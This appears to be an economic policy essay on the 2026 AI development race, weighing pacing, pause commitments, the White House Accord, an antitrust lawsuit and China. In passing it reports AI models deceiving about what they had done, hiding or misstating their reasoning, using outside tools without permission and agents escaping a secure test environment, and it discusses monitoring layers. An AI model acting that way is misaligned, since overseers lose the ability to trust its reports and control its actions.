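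Safety work may speed up less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI seems to help most where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible in much safety research.

### What rivals can see

A lot of AI development happens out of public view. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they sell. Most of the article's more than two dozen sources are anonymous, but the companies have confirmed parts of it. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks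 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Even invited outsiders can't pass on everything they see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July, but METR published it on 5 November. Time horizons probably doubled in those 16 weeks.

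A detection lag of several months seems plausible, though rivals may learn some things sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which progress is secret, fits this situation better than Lambrecht and Perraudin's, in which costs are secret but fixed, so a rival's silence doesn't indicate that it is weak.

A company can announce a pause in a day, but competitors would need to see its computers to know that training had stopped. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, when checking takes one to six months, a firm needs much less trust to stop first than to stop at the same time as its rival. The example assumes an extreme danger, so the exact figures don't carry over, but it suggests that a simultaneous pause would be hard to arrange between developers that take months to check on each other.

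The Hugging Face attack also contradicts the pacing model's assumption that only deployed systems are dangerous, so developers have less reason to cheat in secret than the model implies. Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who similarly said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

### What waiting teaches and what only building teaches

The owner of an ordinary real option waits because news about demand arrives whether or not they invest, but AI developers have learned much of what they know about AI's dangers by building and testing models. *OpenAI's Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments behind the company's new safeguards in August: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have learned of either without building the model.

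A frontier model is like an exploratory oil well in that one company pays for the test and its competitors learn from the result. If competitors gained enough from watching, developers would wait for each other to go first. They haven't, which suggests that followers can't copy enough of what matters, or that they lose too much business while they watch. Anthropic's redactions support both explanations, since it hides methods that it thinks rivals could use.

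Unlike an oil company, a developer can train a model and test it privately before deciding whether to sell it. Training thus gives the developer an option to deploy, which it can abandon if the tests go badly.

But the tests may be getting less informative. Mills's sources say that the most capable internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it. That raises the value of waiting for better tests, if somebody is working on them in the meantime. Such work is expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

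None of the AI race models handles learning well. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can learn while they wait, but they acquire knowledge at random, regardless of what they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms already know the danger. A better model would let a developer choose how much to learn, and would let learning cause accidents.

### More than two players, with more than profit at stake

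Most of these models have two firms that want the same thing, but in the AI market a third company can undo the restraint of the other two. When the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Extra rivals make it harder to start a slowdown. In the earlier pacing example, a leader did better by slowing down if its single rival had at least a 17% chance of joining in. If a leader faced four rivals who decided independently, and slowing down worked only if all four joined, each would need about a 64% chance of joining. This figure is a rough extension of a two-firm result.

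Developers also disagree about how dangerous their systems are. In August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The companies were assessing different models, so both may have been right. But a real disagreement about the hazard could by itself prevent pacing.

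Governments both encourage and discourage caution. The US government asked OpenAI to stagger one release but penalised a company that refused some military uses of its technology. Investors add to the pressure. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and *Axios' OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to reassure Wall Street about growth and governments about safety at the same time.

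Some developers say they race to be the safer leader. Lifland quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But according to Fortune, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

These statements match Tan's "saviour premium", but they are weak evidence of motive, since a company racing for money would have reason to make the same argument. One test would be whether developers slow down when a rival they consider equally careful takes the lead.

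### What developers did in 2026

The clearest case of restraint came on 28 September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it acted without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

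OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so its customers waited a month or two for an upgrade. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 20% a month, so the delay was a real disadvantage in a competitive market. But OpenAI did not necessarily delay its research, and it said that it would concentrate on making later and more capable models safer.

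OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. Business customers don't want software that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and OpenAI was short of computing power that month. Concern about a shared catastrophe may therefore have motivated the decision, but the decision can be explained without it.

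The rest of September looked more like a race. OpenAI announced Astra's upcoming release in the same week that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra and, within the month, two more models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

| Model | What it would have predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
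| Standard preemption race | Early launches, with the follower waiting for demand to triple | Early launches, with rivals close behind |
| Joint waiting | No launches, then several at once | Frequent launches |
| War of attrition over who builds first | Long delays until somebody moves | No long delays |
| Tan | Little response to a serious accident | OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Racing, followed by a permanent stop | Temporary pauses |
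| Pacing with adjustable speed | Pacing together, or racing with occasional attempts to slow down | Racing with brief slowdowns |

The short gaps between launches are consistent with the standard race. In most industries, a follower that waits for demand to triple will wait for years, but Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months. Releases could also cluster for more ordinary reasons, such as new chips reaching every developer at about the same time or companies preparing to sell shares in the same season.

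OpenAI's slowdown in August fits Tan's model poorly but doesn't refute it. In the model, a larger catastrophe doesn't change the race, but a lower chance that the system is safe delays deployment a little. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI reason to revise its estimates of both the size of a catastrophe and the chance that its system is safe.

The pacing model fits the record most closely. OpenAI slowed down, its main rival did not say it would do the same, and OpenAI launched Astra within four weeks. In the model, if no rival joins, a leader that tries to slow down loses little and speeds up again. But OpenAI may instead have launched because its new safeguards were ready, and one episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

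Some delays may slow a developer even less than they appear to. Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A developer could therefore announce many such delays and still be racing.

The same doubt applies to models that companies never release. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but a developer could still use its best model to build the next one, and its rivals would get no chance to study it. Withholding a release could therefore extend the developer's lead and make the race harder to see, even though it would look like restraint to outsiders.

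## The 2026 attempts to agree on a slower pace

The heads of the leading AI companies spent 2026 racing each other while saying they would rather go slower. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a somewhat slower pace would be better but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more time, but thought an agreement with rival countries would be very hard to enforce.

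In June, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Lawfare that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would need a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of "too fast" and someone with the standing to call a pause. None of these existed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

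*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, followed in July. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", which is close to the textbook meaning of a real option, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask their employers to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Such common knowledge has some value even without the tools, because rivals can hold back together only if each expects the others to.

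In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down without halting. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned AI agents might do. Amodei's argument concerns the option value of waiting. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that there was now a great deal to learn and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

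OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Hassabis all agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself.

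### Who promised what

Anthropic made some of its promises without conditions, made one conditional on its rivals, and left the rest to governments.

| Measure | Kind of promise | What it changes in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in each company | Unilateral by Anthropic; OpenAI said it would follow | Detection lag |
| Six-week delay in training the next model | Unilateral by Anthropic | Anthropic's own speed |
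| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Unilateral for 14 days; requested in law for 60 to 90 | Gain from defecting |
| General slowdown or pause | Conditional on verified restraint by rivals | Every firm's speed |
| Common safety standards | Voluntary in part; requested in law | Payoff gap between leading and following |
| Agreement with China | Requested of governments | Entry by outsiders |

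Anthropic has done the most so far. Its embedded evaluators have started work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and over 100 more were following, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

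OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In late September, Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But on the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent. It echoed Amodei's call for guardrails in November.

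The clearest public commitment from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start".

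Only Anthropic has publicly slowed its schedule to match its words, and its rivals have not clearly joined in. In the pacing model, a leader gives up little by starting this way, but this isn't yet an agreement.

### What each measure would change

Embedded evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops, and they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Reports from evaluators inside Anthropic could shorten the detection lag for its rivals by showing them that Anthropic has slowed down, but Anthropic can't learn from those reports what its rivals are doing.

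Even this one-sided transparency makes stopping first more attractive. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, stopping first is worth 6.3 if the rival takes six months on average to notice and 9.1 if it takes one month, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. But Anthropic needs evaluators inside a rival to catch it cheating, so OpenAI's promise to do the same is worth more to Anthropic than Anthropic's own commitment. The evaluators also need to report quickly, because a lag as long as the 16 weeks before METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out would undo much of the benefit.

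Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, fines are unnecessary because rivals punish a breach by speeding up themselves. That works only if each company thinks the danger is great enough to make pacing together better than racing. A company that thinks the danger is small would cheat openly, so restraining it would take the kind of government penalties Karpf describes.

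The 14-day wait directly affects speed. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it during that time. The delay could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The present 14-day wait delays the company's research very little, because the company can keep using the old model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 50% faster, the wait sets the company back by less than five days. A 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's proposed range, would set it back by 30 days. The wait could matter more if new models arrive quickly. Anthropic once released two successive models two and a half months apart, and at that rate a 90-day wait would force it to build each new model with the help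 of the one before last.

A legal limit on every firm's speed would also make cheating less tempting. In the pacing example, safety work moves at half a firm's top speed, and firms prefer pacing together once the hazard reaches 0.5. If a law cut every firm's top speed by a fifth, the gap between full speed and safety work would shrink by two fifths, lowering that cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3. The hazard above which racing at all times stops being an equilibrium would fall from 1 to 0.6. At a hazard of 0.9, where firms could have ended up either racing or pacing without the law, they would no longer race. A voluntary limit by one firm doesn't reduce its rivals' temptation to race, because they can still go at full speed.

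*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" and points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both could be right, since customers may wait six weeks longer for a product while the research behind it is delayed by only days. In that case, the delay adds little safety beyond what Anthropic does with the time, which it says it will spend protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment.

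Common standards reduce the advantage of leading over following. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government or licensed testers could block a model's release, and even its internal training. A company that finished first could not profit from its lead until its model had passed the tests. His fifth principle would block models whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety. This is nearly the same as the pacing strategy, in which firms move no faster than safety work.

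Standards might also weaken each developer's belief that it is the safer one, the belief behind Tan's "saviour premium". They would have to be very convincing, because in the earlier example a perceived difference of one percentage point was enough to keep the race going. That difference would hardly matter if each developer's loss from a catastrophe were 10 instead of 100.

### The antitrust dispute

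Competitors that agree on standards or speed may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

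Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that lobby for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, the administration itself called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", which implies that they wanted to keep competitors out. The companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for what Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as a broad exemption.

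On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They want an injunction and damages of three times the subscribers' loss, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies understood the legal risk. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

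The case has an obvious weakness. Several executives said that AI should slow down, but that falls short of an agreement on how fast to go, and their companies released new models the same month. The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that they lost anything.

The lawsuit could still affect how companies slow down. Companies need shared expectations to stop together, as firms can in *Racing to Ruin*. These expectations come from statements that the plaintiffs cite as evidence of a conspiracy. A company runs much less legal risk if it slows down without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did with all its measures in November. Congress could also set a speed limit without any agreement between companies, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation.

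Some lawyers think existing law already leaves room for cooperation. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. According to another Lawfare article, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce, without new legislation, that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that guidance matters because fear of scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

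A joint pause is the hardest case under antitrust law because companies that agree on a pace restrict what their customers are paying for, while companies that test models together still compete to sell them. Guidance on safety research would therefore protect common standards and shared incident reports much better than it would protect a joint slowdown. In mid-November, lawyers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to clarify it.

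### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics of the companies share the administration's suspicion but want more regulation rather than less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but thinks the industry cannot restrain itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the Accord on similar grounds and called on Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

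Amodei's November proposal answers part of this. Its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, not to small newcomers. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

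But an equal speed limit favors the leader. If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for longer, and a company that was about to overtake it loses its chance. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits until its rival has caught up, but Amodei's plan does not include such a wait. Companies that are behind therefore have a reason to reject the plan, just as owners of the best oil leases refused to pool them on equal terms.

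Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delays, after falling below their initial price the week before. The rise is hard to interpret, because a firm that gives up ground to its rivals should become less valuable. Investors may have expected the rivals or Congress to follow, thought that the delays would cost almost nothing, or liked the prospect of rules that favour the leader, and one morning's trading is too little evidence to distinguish these explanations.

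### Slowing down without China

Even a perfect agreement between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, who could undo it just as a third firm can undo a pact between two others. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that the American lead is long enough for a domestic slowdown to make AI safe.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Amodei himself puts the lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, that lead would last one to two years, and the Americans would make six to twelve months less progress in that time. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer, but the total delay by the time China caught up would be the same. A country that slows down alone can therefore delay its progress by no more than its lead before its rival catches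 up, but Amodei wants an extra year or two.

He replies that the United States can also slow China down, mainly through export controls on advanced chips. If controls held Chinese companies to three quarters of full speed while American companies moved at half speed, the possible delay would double to between one and two years, about what he asks for. Chinese developers might also slow down without being forced to if they rely on copying American models. But controls can fail, and Chinese companies could find ways to do more with fewer chips. On this argument, then, a domestic slowdown looks feasible only while the controls work.

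Others fear that any slowdown would hand the lead to China, and the White House has supported rapid development partly for that reason. Amodei shares some of this fear and rejects a complete pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. His argument is more convincing for a short slowdown than for one that uses up the whole lead.

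A treaty would remove the problem if both countries kept it. The Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026), a response to Anthropic's proposal in June, argues that research on verification will not produce such a treaty, because the hard part is getting rival states to commit. The United States and China have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei thinks that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, that joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. Unlike the speed limit, the ban would hardly slow anyone down.
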